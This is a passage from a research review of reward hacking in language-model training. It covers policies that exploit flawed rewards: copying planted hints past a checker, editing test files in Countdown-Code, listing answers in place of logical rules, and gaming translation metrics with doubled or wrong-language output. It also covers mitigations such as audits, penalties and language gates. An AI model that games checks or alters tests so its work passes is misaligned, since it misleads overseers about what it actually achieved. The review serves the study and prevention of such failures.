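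To train a reward model, Zhang and colleagues sampled ten different answers to each training puzzle and labelled each with its true score of 1, 0.1 or 0. If all ten had the same score, they sampled ten more. Because a program supplied the labels, careless or inconsistent human raters can't explain the reward model's errors.

The first test of the reward model used best-of-$n$ sampling. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved when one of $n$ answers was selected by the reward model's score, and when it was selected by the true score.

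| Puzzles | $n$ | Reward model chooses | True score chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training puzzles | 5 | 62.5 | 64.6 |
| New puzzles, familiar types | 5 | 60.0 | 61.9 |
| Unfamiliar types | 5 | 10.5 | 14.4 |
| Unfamiliar types | 20 | 12.7 | 26.9 |

On familiar puzzle types, the reward model was almost as good as the exact checker. If the five answers to a new puzzle included a correct one, it chose a correct one 97% of the time. On unfamiliar types, it did so 73% of the time with five answers and 47% with twenty. Sampling twenty answers instead of five nearly doubled the share of these puzzles with at least one correct answer, but the share for which the reward model chose a correct answer rose by only 2.2 percentage points.

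Zhang and colleagues then trained the policy with PPO, once against the true score and once against the reward model. Accuracy kept rising on both familiar and unfamiliar types with the true score, but with the reward model it rose for about 2,500 steps and then fell below its starting level. They attribute the fall to answers unlike any that the reward model had seen in training. The two runs also differed in learning rate, batch size and discount factor, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean. But the reward-model run had a learning rate ten times lower and much larger batches, which would normally make training steadier.

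### Two outputs and their scores

The paper prints six outputs from another run against the reward model, this time without any regularisation, in which performance quickly dropped to zero. One of them answers a puzzle with the numbers 2, 2, 7 and 7 and the target 24:

$$7-2=5,\quad 7+5=12,\quad 2\times 12=24$$

This is correct, so its true score is 1, and the reward model gave it 6.03. Another output has the numbers 3, 7, 4 and 2 and the same target:

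$$3\times 7=21,\quad 4-2=2,\quad 21+2=23$$

The answer misses the target by one, but the reward model gave it 4.20. Zhang and colleagues point out that the reward model separates right from wrong answers much less sharply than the true score does, and that late in training the policy tended to keep producing wrong answers that earned moderate to high rewards.

These examples are weaker evidence than the fall in accuracy. The reward model learned only from comparisons between answers to the same puzzle, so its scores aren't necessarily comparable across puzzles. The policy also can't choose its puzzle, so it can't raise its score by switching to a different one. A wrong answer that outscored a correct one on the same puzzle would be stronger evidence, but the list has no such pair, because the only two outputs with the same numbers and target are both wrong.

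The printed true scores also contain a mistake. The paper gives the second output a true score of 0.0, although its own rule gives 0.1 to correct arithmetic that misses the target. The other three wrong answers on the list have the same scoring mistake. Accuracy figures are unaffected, since only a score of 1 counts as solved. But if the reward model's labels contained the same mistake, they did not distinguish correct arithmetic that misses the target from false arithmetic. The highest-scoring output of the six, at 8.92, has a printed true score of 1.0 and contains the step "7−7=1". The step is probably a misprint for 7/7, which would make the solution correct.

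All four wrong answers are therefore valid under the definitions used here. The study clearly shows reward hacking, but six outputs can't show how often the policy wrote false arithmetic.

### Limiting where the policy can go

The main runs had no KL penalty because Zhang and colleagues couldn't find a weight that worked. A likely reason is that the penalty for making a rare correct solution common is as large as the penalty for making an equally rare exploit common.

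Their alternative restricts which tokens the policy may use but not how often it uses them. For each token of an answer, the developer computes the supervised model's next-token probabilities and finds the top-$p$ set, the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. If any token in the answer is outside its set, the whole answer gets a fixed penalty instead of its reward. Zhang and colleagues used $p=0.95$ and a penalty of −40, far below any of the printed scores.

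Suppose the supervised model gives five candidate tokens probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.03. The first four add up to 0.97, so they form the set. The policy can raise the fourth token's probability from 0.04 to 1 without penalty, but using the fifth token even once forfeits the reward. The rule therefore keeps the policy near outputs like those used to train the reward model, without restricting its choice among them.

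A familiar answer can still be invalid. The supervised model got its arithmetic right 99% of the time, so a false sum will often need a token outside the set. But the model missed the target in more than half of the familiar puzzles, so many well-formed wrong answers will pass. The rule also gets stricter as answers get longer. If each token has a 2% chance of being outside its set, a 10-token answer passes 82% of the time and a 100-token answer only 13% of the time.

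The results suggest that the top-$p$ rule delays hacking but doesn't prevent it. The run that peaked at about 2,500 steps probably used this rule, since it is among the settings listed for PPO with the reward model. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) takes a related approach, lowering the value function's estimates for tokens that a baseline policy doesn't support. Both methods address a reward model's errors on unfamiliar outputs but can't correct its errors on familiar ones.

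Zhang and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. With 86,000 pairs, it needed strong regularisation to stay stable and did no better than supervised fine-tuning on unfamiliar types of puzzle.

### A checker that reads only the last two digits

A reward computed by a program can have exploitable errors, just as a neural network can. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) used a program with a deliberate blind spot as the reward. They trained Qwen2-0.5B, a model with about half a billion parameters, using LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

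Each prompt gives six digits, all 1 or 2, and a rule for replacing each digit with a pair. If the rule turns 1 into 21 and 2 into 12, the input 1 1 2 1 2 2 becomes 21 21 12 21 12 12. An answer is correct only if all twelve digits are right, but the reward depends only on the last two. The prompt also contains a hint with the correct last pair and at least one error before it, for example 11 21 22 12 11 12. A policy that copies the hint gets the full reward for a wrong answer.

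Before reinforcement learning, Moya and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on a mixture of demonstrations. In their main setting, 30% of these gave the correct solution, 30% copied the hint and 40% had a wrong final digit. They then ran GRPO for 20 rounds with no KL penalty, using two prompts per round and eight answers per prompt, and repeated the run with five random seeds.

On test prompts, the share of answers the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. This happened with every seed. Each run needed only 320 sampled answers, so a team watching the reward alone would have thought training had quickly and almost completely succeeded.

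The checker gives no credit to answers in the wrong format, so these hacks are validly formatted but wrong answers. Answers had to pass a format check throughout, but this did not help because copying the hint satisfies the check.

Moya and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different mixture of demonstrations: 40% correct, 40% copied and 20% rejected. Acceptance rose from 80.5% to 98.8%, and correctness fell from 31.2% to 0.5%. They caution that changing the mixture also changes how the policy responds to training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starting proportions.

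### Why hacks can crowd out correct answers

The checker gives correct answers and hacks the same reward, so it isn't obvious why hacks should win. Let $p$ be the share of answers that the checker accepts and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are hacks. The share of correct answers is then $p(1-q)$, and with dots for rates of change, it changes at the rate

$$(1-q)\,\dot p - p\,\dot q$$

Correctness increases with acceptance and decreases as the hacked share, $q$, rises. Moya and colleagues prove that training produces reward hacking if and only if, at some point, the drop in correctness from a rising $q$ is larger than the increase from rising acceptance. In their main experiment, $q$ rose from 56.2% to 97.8%, and the resulting drop was many times larger than the increase from acceptance.

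Their main proposition gives the condition under which $q$ grows. It divides answers into correct ones ($G$), hacks ($H$) and rejected ones ($N$). For each group, $\bar s$ is the gradient of the logarithm of the group's probability, which is the direction in weight space that makes the group more probable fastest. Let $v=\bar s_H-\bar s_G$ be the direction that favours hacks over correct answers. Then $q$ rises exactly when

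$$v^\top(\bar s_G-\bar s_N) \;+\; q\,\lVert v\rVert^2 \;>\; 0$$

The first term is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers. The second term, which reflects the hacks' own contribution to the reward signal, is never negative. For given gradients it grows with $q$, so hacking can reinforce itself, but a sufficiently negative first term can still reverse the growth in hacking.

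The simplest case has one prompt and three possible answers, one from each group, each with its own independently adjustable weight. The log odds of a hack against a correct answer change at the rate $(1-p)(p_H-p_G)$, where $p_H$ and $p_G$ are the probabilities of the hack and the correct answer, so whichever is already more common becomes more likely relative to the other. Both starting points in the digit experiment had more hacks than correct answers (39.1% against 30.5%, and 49.2% against 31.2%), so this case predicts the direction of both results.

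This doesn't hold for every policy, because a neural network's answers share weights. Moya and colleagues also trained small artificial policies that choose from a fixed list of answers. When 10% of accepted answers were hacks at the start, reward and correctness rose together for the whole recorded period. At 30%, correctness rose at first and then fell, even though correct answers were more common than hacks at the start. At 50%, correctness fell throughout.

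The proofs assume that the checker accepts every correct answer and that training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. The digit checker meets the first condition, but GRPO with sampled answers doesn't meet the second. The language-model runs therefore support the theory, but the proofs don't cover them.

### What audits add

Moya and colleagues also prove that no monitor can guarantee to detect hacks from the training record alone, meaning the prompts, the answers, the checker's verdicts and anything computed from them. If the checker returns the same verdicts in a world where every accepted answer is correct and in one where some are hacks, training produces the same record in both, and a monitor must give the same response. The result applies to guarantees that cover every possible task. A monitor that uses knowledge of the task, such as the fact that all twelve digits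 matter, can do better.

Their remedy is to audit some accepted answers for correctness and use the results to estimate the direction in weight space that makes hacks more common. Each training update then subtracts a step in that direction. A refined version, projected audit correction, first removes the part of the direction that would change the overall acceptance rate. The table shows results on test prompts as percentages of all answers. Results for trained policies are averaged over five seeds.

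| Training | Accepted | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5 | 30.5 | 39.1 |
| GRPO alone | 99.4 | 2.2 | 97.2 |
| Plain correction, all accepted answers audited | 99.7 | 98.4 | 1.2 |
| Plain correction, a quarter audited | 99.5 | 96.1 | 3.4 |
| Projected correction, all accepted answers audited | 98.9 | 97.2 | 1.7 |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5 | 95.2 | 4.4 |

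Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took 72 audits per run on average, compared with 293 for full auditing, and kept nearly all of the benefit. The projection made learning faster but made no useful difference by the end of training. After five rounds of full auditing, correctness was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it.

A program carries out the audits here, so they need no human labor and are always right. Once training uses the audits, the audited answers no longer provide an independent measure of the true score. A developer who relies on human audits would therefore need to keep some prompts out of the correction and use them only for evaluation.

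### How a few bad examples matter later

Moya and colleagues planted hacks in the supervised data on purpose, while *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied hacks that got into such data by accident. The task is again to combine given numbers to reach a target, but it is set as a small programming job. The policy receives one file with the numbers, the target and a space for the answer, and another with the code that tests the answer. It returns both files.

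The policy is meant to fill in a valid expression, but it can also pass by changing the test or by changing the problem into one it can solve. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes. A separate program checks whether the expression solves the original problem, and the true score is 1 only if it does. An output with a proxy reward of 1 and a true score of 0 counts as a hack. The policy trains on the proxy reward plus a basic format reward and never receives the true score.

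Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO and no supervised fine-tuning on the task. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack. The other six got better at the real task, even though they could have used the same loophole.

Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned those six models on demonstrations from o4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, before reinforcement learning. When o4-mini failed to find a solution, it sometimes altered the test. They followed the common practice of keeping every demonstration that passed the test, which can't filter out hacks because hacks pass by definition. Fewer than 200 of the 15,599 remaining demonstrations, about 1.2%, were hacks.

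All six models hardly hacked after supervised fine-tuning, but during reinforcement learning the hacking rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B climbed to between 80% and 90%, and their true scores fell. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked 96.3% of problems when it always chose the most probable token and 85.0% when it sampled at random. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

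Khalifa and colleagues varied the proportion of hacks while keeping the amount of data fixed. They built sets of 2,000 demonstrations in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks, and trained three 3-billion-parameter models on each set. All three models started hacking earlier when the proportion was higher. Llama-3.2-3B's hacking rate eventually reached about 80% with every mixture. With the 5% mixture, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%. Both reached 45% to 52% with the 10% and 20% mixtures.

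The proportion of bad examples seems to matter more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B hacked far more after 100 bad examples among 2,000 than after nearly 200 among 15,599. The larger set also involved more training, so this comparison is only suggestive. The result for Qwen2.5-3B is harder to interpret because the model had reached about 60% in the earlier experiment without any demonstrations. Demonstrations that are 95% honest may therefore restrain a model that would otherwise find the loophole by itself.

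The demonstrations also influenced the kind of hack. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen o4-mini's examples, almost always altered the test, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had seen none, always changed the target to a number it could reach.

Khalifa and colleagues next tested three of the trained models on ordinary programming problems from the standard HumanEval benchmark. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, they measured the share that did so by exploiting the tests, for instance by returning stored answers. This share rose from 4% before any fine-tuning to 41% after reinforcement learning for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On harder problems from a LeetCode dataset, no model exceeded 14%. No exact checker can decide whether a program exploits its tests, so they used a judge model. Its agreement with human annotators was moderate to substantial,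 so these figures are less certain than those for the original task.

### Removing the hacks from Countdown-Code

Deleting the hacks from the demonstrations before supervised fine-tuning worked best. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then rarely hacked during reinforcement learning and solved about 78% of problems, more than under any other treatment. This method requires computing the true score of every demonstration once.

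Penalizing hacks during reinforcement learning also worked. Khalifa and colleagues reduced the reward for a hack from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. All three penalties brought the hacking rate below 20%, larger ones did so faster, and honest performance kept improving. They note that applying the penalty here doesn't require knowing the right answer, because comparing the returned files with the originals reveals any tampering.

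Because GRPO normalises rewards within each group, this penalty has an effect only in groups that contain an honest solution. In a group of only hacks and failures, the hacks earn the only reward (leaving format aside), so their advantage is the same whether each earns 0.25 or 1. If a hack earns 0.25 and a group of eight contains one honest solution, four hacks and three failures, the mean reward is 0.25 and the hacks get no advantage. The penalty's success suggests that the policy still produced honest solutions often enough for groups containing one to be common. The penalty might have less effect on a harder task.

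Changing the prompt worked less well. The standard prompt didn't forbid changes to the test file. Adding a mild prohibition reduced hacking but left the true score near 40%, and a stricter one reduced it to zero. Inoculation prompting describes the loophole in the prompt during training and removes this instruction afterwards. It almost eliminated hacking at test time, but honest performance fell early in training and recovered only partly.

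### Lists in place of rules

Most of the hacks above are well-formed wrong answers or altered tests. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) describes one that breaks the task's central instruction. The policy sees the direction of each train in a set and the features of its cars, and must write a logical rule that explains which trains go east, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The usual checker applies the output to the trains in the prompt, so an output that lists each train's direction passes, even though it is invalid because it contains no rule.

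A second checker renames all the trains and cars before it applies the output. A rule about red cars still works, because the colours haven't changed, but a list of the old names fails. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps with identical settings except for the checker that supplied the reward. With the usual checker, the training reward and the score under renaming rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept climbing while the score under renaming levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. With the renaming checker, the gap stayed close to zero.

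Only the checker differed between the runs, so the comparison is good evidence that the checker caused the difference in results, though each checker had only one run. Nobody had to plant the flaw, since checking a rule against the given examples is a natural choice. The renaming test depends on this task's logical form, so developers can't apply it to translations or summaries.

### Toy tasks and planted flaws

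Exact checking restricts these studies to narrow tasks, and the flaws in those tasks are often easier to exploit than ordinary ones. Moya and colleagues put the hint in every prompt and taught the policy to copy it. Khalifa and colleagues gave the policy write access to its own test, which they say also happens in production systems. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), researchers specified a checker's errors by hand on a simple task. Depending on the pattern of errors, training was merely slower, got stuck or collapsed, and the checker's overall error rate poorly predicted which would happen. The researchers acknowledge that real checkers have several interacting faults, which also depend on the prompt.

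Flaws that nobody planted can do much less damage. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026; not the Zhang of the puzzle study) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 problems from MBPP, a public set of short Python exercises. Each problem has about three tests, which some wrong programs pass. One group of runs used these tests as the reward, and another used about 105 tests per problem. Each group had five seeds and 400 steps of GRPO, and Zhang preregistered the main analysis.

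On held-out problems, the runs with weak tests ended only 0.20 percentage points behind, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75 points. Of the 2,821 programs that the weak tests rewarded but that failed the larger set, about 48% were actually wrong, and the others failed because of quirks in the tests. The share of such programs was already at its long-run level in the first training steps, and the untrained models wrote the same wrong programs.

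One likely reason for the difference is that these errors had nothing in common that the policy could learn. In the largest category that Zhang examined, all 55 wrong programs were different, whereas copying the hint worked on all of Moya and colleagues' prompts. But the larger test set is not an exact checker, so some wrong programs may have passed it too. Also, 400 steps may be too few to rule out slow growth, because the takeover in Li and colleagues' mathematical model could take 10,000 updates or more.

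## Translation and summarisation models trained against learned quality scores

The weak tests in Zhang's coding study did little damage, perhaps because their errors had no pattern that the policy could learn. Learned quality scores for translation also have errors that nobody introduced deliberately, but these errors follow patterns, and in the worst runs, training against the scores ruined most of the output.

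The evidence from translation is unusually clear. The reward is a published quality-estimation model, so anyone can download it and rescore the outputs. A program can check whether an output is in the requested language and has a plausible length for the source sentence. Standard test sets include human reference translations, so the outputs can also be scored with reference-based metrics, and bilingual people can judge the outputs directly.

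BLEU, the oldest of the reference-based metrics used here, counts the short word sequences that an output shares with the reference. spBLEU does the same with word fragments, which makes it usable across many languages, and chrF counts shared character sequences. COMET, BLEURT and xCOMET are neural networks trained on human ratings, and their scores match human judgements of ordinary translations more closely. Overlap counts are still better at detecting output in the wrong language, because even a fluent German sentence shares almost no words with an English reference.

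Summarisation has fewer checkable rules, so the early evidence came from human judgement. In the 2020 study *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against one reward model with different KL penalties and asked people to judge the summaries. OpenAI's article about the study, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, reports that the best summaries had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of human-written ones. Optimising further made the summaries worse. One over-optimised summary, of a post by a man who wondered if he was too old at 28 to start gymnastics, began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ended in swearing. It is short, in English and on topic, so it would pass a simple validity check. Milder effects are even harder to classify. The study's recommended policies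 drifted to the longest summaries allowed, because labellers tended to prefer long ones. People preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, or 65% after controlling for length.

### Best-of-eight training in twelve settings

He and colleagues looked for the same pattern in translation, using two small policies, the general language model Llama-2-7B and the translation model NLLB-200-1.3B, which covers 200 languages. They trained each policy with supervised fine-tuning on human translations, then with best-of-eight training on sentences that had no translation. The second stage used 1,024 sentences per round, for 10 rounds with Llama and 20 with NLLB.

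The experiments covered 12 settings, combining two policies, three quality-estimation models and two language groups. The high-resource group paired English with Chinese and with German, and had 2 million translated sentences for supervised fine-tuning. The low-resource group paired Ukrainian with English and with Czech, and had 200,000. Each policy learned all four translation directions in a group at once. Two of the rewards, COMET-QE-DA and COMET-QE-MQM, are reference-free variants of the COMET metric, while the third, UniTE-MUP, has a different design. COMET-QE-DA is the model that gave 5.60 to the translation with added drinking advice and 2.84 to the correct one. Repeated selection can make even a rare error of this kind common.

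With COMET-QE-DA as the reward, BLEURT fell while the reward rose in three of the four settings. In two of these, BLEURT rose before it fell, so a developer tracking it could have stopped training near the peak. In the third, the most severe case, BLEURT fell from the start. The table shows NLLB's test results on the low-resource languages before and after this training.

| Direction | COMET before | COMET after | BLEURT before | BLEURT after |
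|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Ukrainian | 83.1 | 85.2 | 70.2 | 72.5 |
| Ukrainian to English | 71.1 | 64.7 | 62.7 | 33.2 |
| Ukrainian to Czech | 73.2 | 70.5 | 61.5 | 29.7 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 57.3 | 73.8 | 43.4 | 30.1 |
| Average | 71.2 | 73.6 | 59.4 | 41.4 |

Average COMET rose modestly, so a developer who saw only that score would have reported a success. Most of the rise came from Czech to Ukrainian, where COMET rose by 16.5 points and BLEURT fell by 13.3. Both metrics fell in the two directions out of Ukrainian, but COMET fell much less. Both metrics improved from English to Ukrainian.

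He and colleagues read the outputs and found severe wrong-language errors. COMET seems to have scored these outputs too highly, even though it compares them with a reference translation. chrF, which uses no neural network, supports the BLEURT results. It fell from between 26 and 45 to about 10 in each of the three damaged directions, and a score that low would be consistent with text in the wrong alphabet.

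The fall of 18 BLEURT points from the starting model is puzzling, because the paper reports test scores for the checkpoint that did best on a development set, which should have limited the fall. If that checkpoint was chosen by BLEURT, the first round must already have lowered the score by about that much. A simpler explanation would be that it was chosen by COMET, which would mean that the related metric also led to a poor choice of checkpoint.

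### Disqualifying wrong lengths and languages

The remedy was to subtract a penalty $P$ from the reward of any output in the wrong language or with an implausible length. With $|y|/|x|$ for the ratio of the translation's length to the source's,

$$r^{+}(x,y)=\begin{cases} r(x,y)-P & \text{if } |y|/|x|\notin[L,U] \text{ or the language is wrong}\\ r(x,y) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

He and colleagues set $P$ to infinity, so the rule rejects any translation whose length ratio falls outside the interval from $L$ to $U$. They chose $L$ and $U$ separately for each language pair so that the interval covered the most common half of the length ratios in the supervised training data. This is strict, since about half of those human translations would fail, but best-of-eight training needs only one of the eight samples to pass. If each sample had an even and independent chance of passing, all eight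 would fail for only 0.4% of sentences.

The next table gives average BLEURT on the test sets. In each reward column, the first number is for training without the penalty and the second for training with it.

| Policy and languages | Before | COMET-QE-DA | COMET-QE-MQM | UniTE-MUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, high-resource | 67.6 | 69.7 / 70.3 | 70.5 / 70.9 | 69.4 / 70.1 |
| Llama-2-7B, low-resource | 58.6 | 69.6 / 69.5 | 61.5 / 64.8 | 68.6 / 69.0 |
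| NLLB-200-1.3B, high-resource | 61.2 | 61.7 / 63.1 | 68.9 / 69.4 | 61.0 / 60.5 |
| NLLB-200-1.3B, low-resource | 59.4 | 41.4 / 65.9 | 51.9 / 65.6 | 39.4 / 65.8 |

The penalty improved the result in 10 of the 12 settings. Most of the improvements are small, and without repeated runs a difference of half a point means little. The effect was much larger in the bottom row, where the penalty turned losses of 7.5 to 20 points into gains of more than 6, whichever network supplied the reward. Without the penalty, training against UniTE-MUP did as much damage as training against COMET-QE-DA, so the problem isn't limited to one family of scorers.

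Training without the penalty still beat the starting model in 8 of the 12 settings. A flawed reward can therefore be worth using, at least when there is a reasonably independent metric for choosing which checkpoint to keep. Results also depended on the policy being trained. With the same low-resource languages and the same reward (COMET-QE-DA), Llama gained 11 points and NLLB lost 18. NLLB may have initially produced more wrong-language samples, which would give the selection step more of them to choose. But NLLB also trained at ten times the learning rate and for twice as many rounds, so the comparison doesn't isolate a cause.

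With the penalty, the reward rose much more slowly, and in one setting it fell while BLEURT rose. He and colleagues also tried minimum risk training, which adjusts the probabilities of all the sampled translations according to their rewards instead of training only on the highest-scoring one. The reward again rose as quality declined, so the problem doesn't depend on best-of-eight selection. The remedy might depend on it, however, because minimum risk training didn't converge reliably with a penalty of 1.

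Professional translators then compared Llama's translations between English and Chinese before training and after training with the penalty. They judged the trained model's output equal or better for 92.5% of translations into Chinese and 87.3% of those into English. These figures count ties as successes, so they are better evidence that training did no harm than that it helped. The comparison also used a high-resource language pair and a model for which the penalty had made little difference.

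### Five ways to score well on MetricX

Liu and colleagues encountered the same problem with a newer scorer, a different training method and far more languages. They wanted to improve translation for languages with few human translations, so they trained with GRPO on 254,000 untranslated sentences, covering 1,016 translation directions. The reward came from MetricX-24, which had agreed most closely with human ratings in a 2024 comparison of metrics. It scores translations from −25 to 0, where 0 is perfect.

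Policies trained on this reward alone failed in five ways:

- In a self-generated reference, the output contains the translation twice.
- In a non-translation, the output paraphrases the source sentence in its original language.
- A wrong-language output translates the sentence into a language that the prompt didn't ask for.
- Over-translation adds content that isn't in the source.
- Under-translation leaves content out.

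One of the printed examples is an English sentence about the founder of the doorbell company Ring, which the policy should translate into Chinese. A Japanese translation scored −3.59, and a Chinese one with invented details about the company's early business scored −3.70. An English paraphrase, which translates nothing, scored −0.66. A scorer that mainly checks whether two sentences mean the same thing will rate a paraphrase as a near-perfect match, and Liu and colleagues note that an exact copy of the source gets a perfect score. They don't print a score for a correct translation alongside these, so the examples show leniency towards errors, but only the training runs can show that training favours them.

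In preliminary experiments, the half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct gave a doubled translation in 100% of cases after training against MetricX scores alone. A typical output gave a Chinese translation, then the words "Chinese translation:", then the same translation again.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to MetricX's input format. The network can grade a translation with or without a human reference, and in both cases its input is a single string of text. Without a reference, the string contains the source and the translation. With one, it also contains the reference. A doubled translation makes the first kind of string look like the second, and the network appears to treat the second copy as a human reference, which the first copy matches word for word. They didn't test this explanation separately, but it fits the network's design, and xCOMET, which has a similar design,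 gave one such output 89.97 out of 100. The length rule used by He and colleagues would probably have caught doubled translations, since they are about twice the normal length.

The larger policies learned to translate into the wrong language instead of doubling their translations. LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters, wrote 7.67% of its translations in the wrong language before training and 92.43% after training on MetricX alone. Its spBLEU fell from 15.73 to 1.47 for translation out of seven representative languages and from 18.81 to 3.27 for translation into them. The runs included a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, which didn't prevent this.

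### A gate for language and a score for coverage

The method that Liu and colleagues propose, WALAR, keeps MetricX as the main part of the reward and adds a language gate and a word-alignment score:

$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases} -25 & \text{if the language is wrong}\\ r_{\text{QE}}(x,y)+20\,r_{\text{WA}}(x,y') & \text{if the language is right}\end{cases}$$

Here $r_{\text{QE}}$ is the MetricX score, $r_{\text{WA}}$ is the word-alignment score, and $y'$ is the output with any passages in a foreign language masked. The alignment score runs from 0 to 1, so outputs in the right language score between −25 and +20. Outputs in the wrong language get −25, the lowest value in that range, as a gate requires.

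The alignment score measures whether the output covers the source and adds nothing to it. A multilingual network represents each word as a vector, and the method pairs a source word with an output word when the vectors are similar enough in both directions. Precision $P$ is the number of pairs divided by the number of output words, and recall $R$ is the number of pairs divided by the number of source words. The score combines the two:

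$$r_{\text{WA}}=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose a source and its translation both have 20 words, of which 18 pair up. Precision and recall are both 0.9, so the score is 0.9 and adds 18 points to the reward. If the policy appends 20 words with no counterpart in the source, precision drops to 0.45 and the score to 0.6. The bonus falls to 12 points, so the addition increases the total reward only if it raises the MetricX score by more than 6. Omitting content also lowers the score, by reducing recall.

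The policy could also raise its word-alignment score by leaving source words untranslated, because a copied word aligns perfectly with itself. In preliminary experiments, the language identifier, GlotLID, often missed the resulting mix of languages, so Liu and colleagues added a second tool, MaskLID, which finds passages in another language and masks them before the alignment is scored.

The ablation trained LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca on each version of the reward. The table's spBLEU and xCOMET scores are for translation out of the seven languages, and every wrong-language output receives the minimum xCOMET score.

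| Reward | Wrong language (%) | Average length in tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.67 | 83.0 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| MetricX alone | 92.43 | 40.0 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language gate | 3.96 | 79.1 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| MetricX, gate and word alignment | 4.44 | 65.2 | 18.11 | 70.25 |

The gate nearly eliminated wrong-language outputs, but spBLEU remained more than 3 points below the untrained model's. With the easiest exploit blocked, the policy could still gain from others that the gate didn't check for. Liu and colleagues attribute the low score to over-translation. The output lengths only partly support this explanation, since the gated model's outputs were longer than the human references, which averaged 62 tokens, but the untrained model's were longer still. Word alignment brought output length close to that of the references and raised spBLEU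 above its starting value.

The short outputs under MetricX alone may not be under-translations. Languages differ in how many tokens they need for the same content, so switching language can shorten an output without omitting anything. The xCOMET score of 0.01 is also lower than expected if 7.57% of outputs were in the right language, but the two figures may cover different sets of languages, since xCOMET doesn't support every language in the test.

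The best weight for word alignment depended on the metric. On validation data, raising the weight from 0 to 20 increased spBLEU from 12.9 to 19.7, and raising it further to 25 lowered spBLEU to 16.7. MetricX was best at a weight of 0, and xCOMET at 5. Liu and colleagues chose 20 based on spBLEU, partly because training against one neural metric may inflate the scores of others. If they had relied on MetricX, they would have dropped word alignment and scored almost 7 spBLEU points lower.

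Across all 1,414 test directions, the full reward raised LLaMAX's average spBLEU from 17.27 to 19.49. Its average rating from Gemini 3 Flash, a judge model that also received the reference translations, rose from 57.25 to 67.03 out of 100. The other two policies improved less, with spBLEU gains of 0.5 points for Qwen3-8B and about 1 point for the 4-billion-parameter TranslateGemma. A simpler method achieved much of LLaMAX's improvement, raising its spBLEU to 18.82. It sampled 32 translations of each sentence and used the one with the highest WALAR reward for supervised fine-tuning.

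Native speakers compared translations from the untrained and fully trained LLaMAX, presented in an order that did not reveal which was which. From Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred the trained model's translation in 42% of cases and rated 34% equal, which leaves 24% for the untrained model. From English to Kannada, the figures were 51%, 39% and 10%. Improvements therefore outnumbered losses in both directions, which a combined count of "better or equal" would not show.

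### Faults that pass the checks

A language gate depends on accurate language identification, which He and colleagues warn is unreliable for languages with very little data. A learned reward is most attractive for these languages because translations are scarce. Closely related languages are also likely to cause identification errors. Liu and colleagues' examples of wrong-language output include Portuguese instead of Spanish and Slovak instead of Polish. If the identifier mistakes a correct translation for text in a related language, the gate gives it a score of −25, and training discourages it as strongly as nonsense.

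WALAR used the same language identifier, GlotLID, in both its reward and its evaluation, so any outputs that fool it would pass both. This doesn't affect the 92.43% figure, because the reward in that run included no language check. The improvement under the gate is less certain. After full training, GlotLID still classed 7% to 8% of translations out of the seven languages as being in the wrong language, compared with 10% to 11% before. Some of these may be GlotLID's errors rather than the policy's, and the percentages can't show how many.

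Hallucinations, which are fluent statements with no basis in the source, can pass both a language check and a length check. He and colleagues say that their penalty does not solve this problem. Training with the penalty ended below the starting model in only one setting, NLLB on high-resource languages with UniTE-MUP as the reward, and they suspect other kinds of errors there. The drop was only 0.7 points, so it could also be due to chance. Word alignment should catch invented sentences, because their words have no counterparts in the source. It would probably miss many changes of meaning, since words like "rose" and "fell" appear in similar contexts and could easily align.

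Vague translations are even harder to write a rule against. *Translation with Thought* (2026) describes a policy, also trained with GRPO, whose COMET-type reward stayed high while BLEU fell rapidly. The policy had learned to write loose paraphrases or copy words from the source. The remedy was a reward that combined BLEU with COMET. This needs a reference translation for every training sentence, so it wouldn't work on the untranslated text that He and Liu used. BLEU also stops being an independent measure once it is part of the reward. And a fall in BLEU is weaker evidence of poor translation when the outputs are paraphrases, because BLEU gives good paraphrases low scores too.

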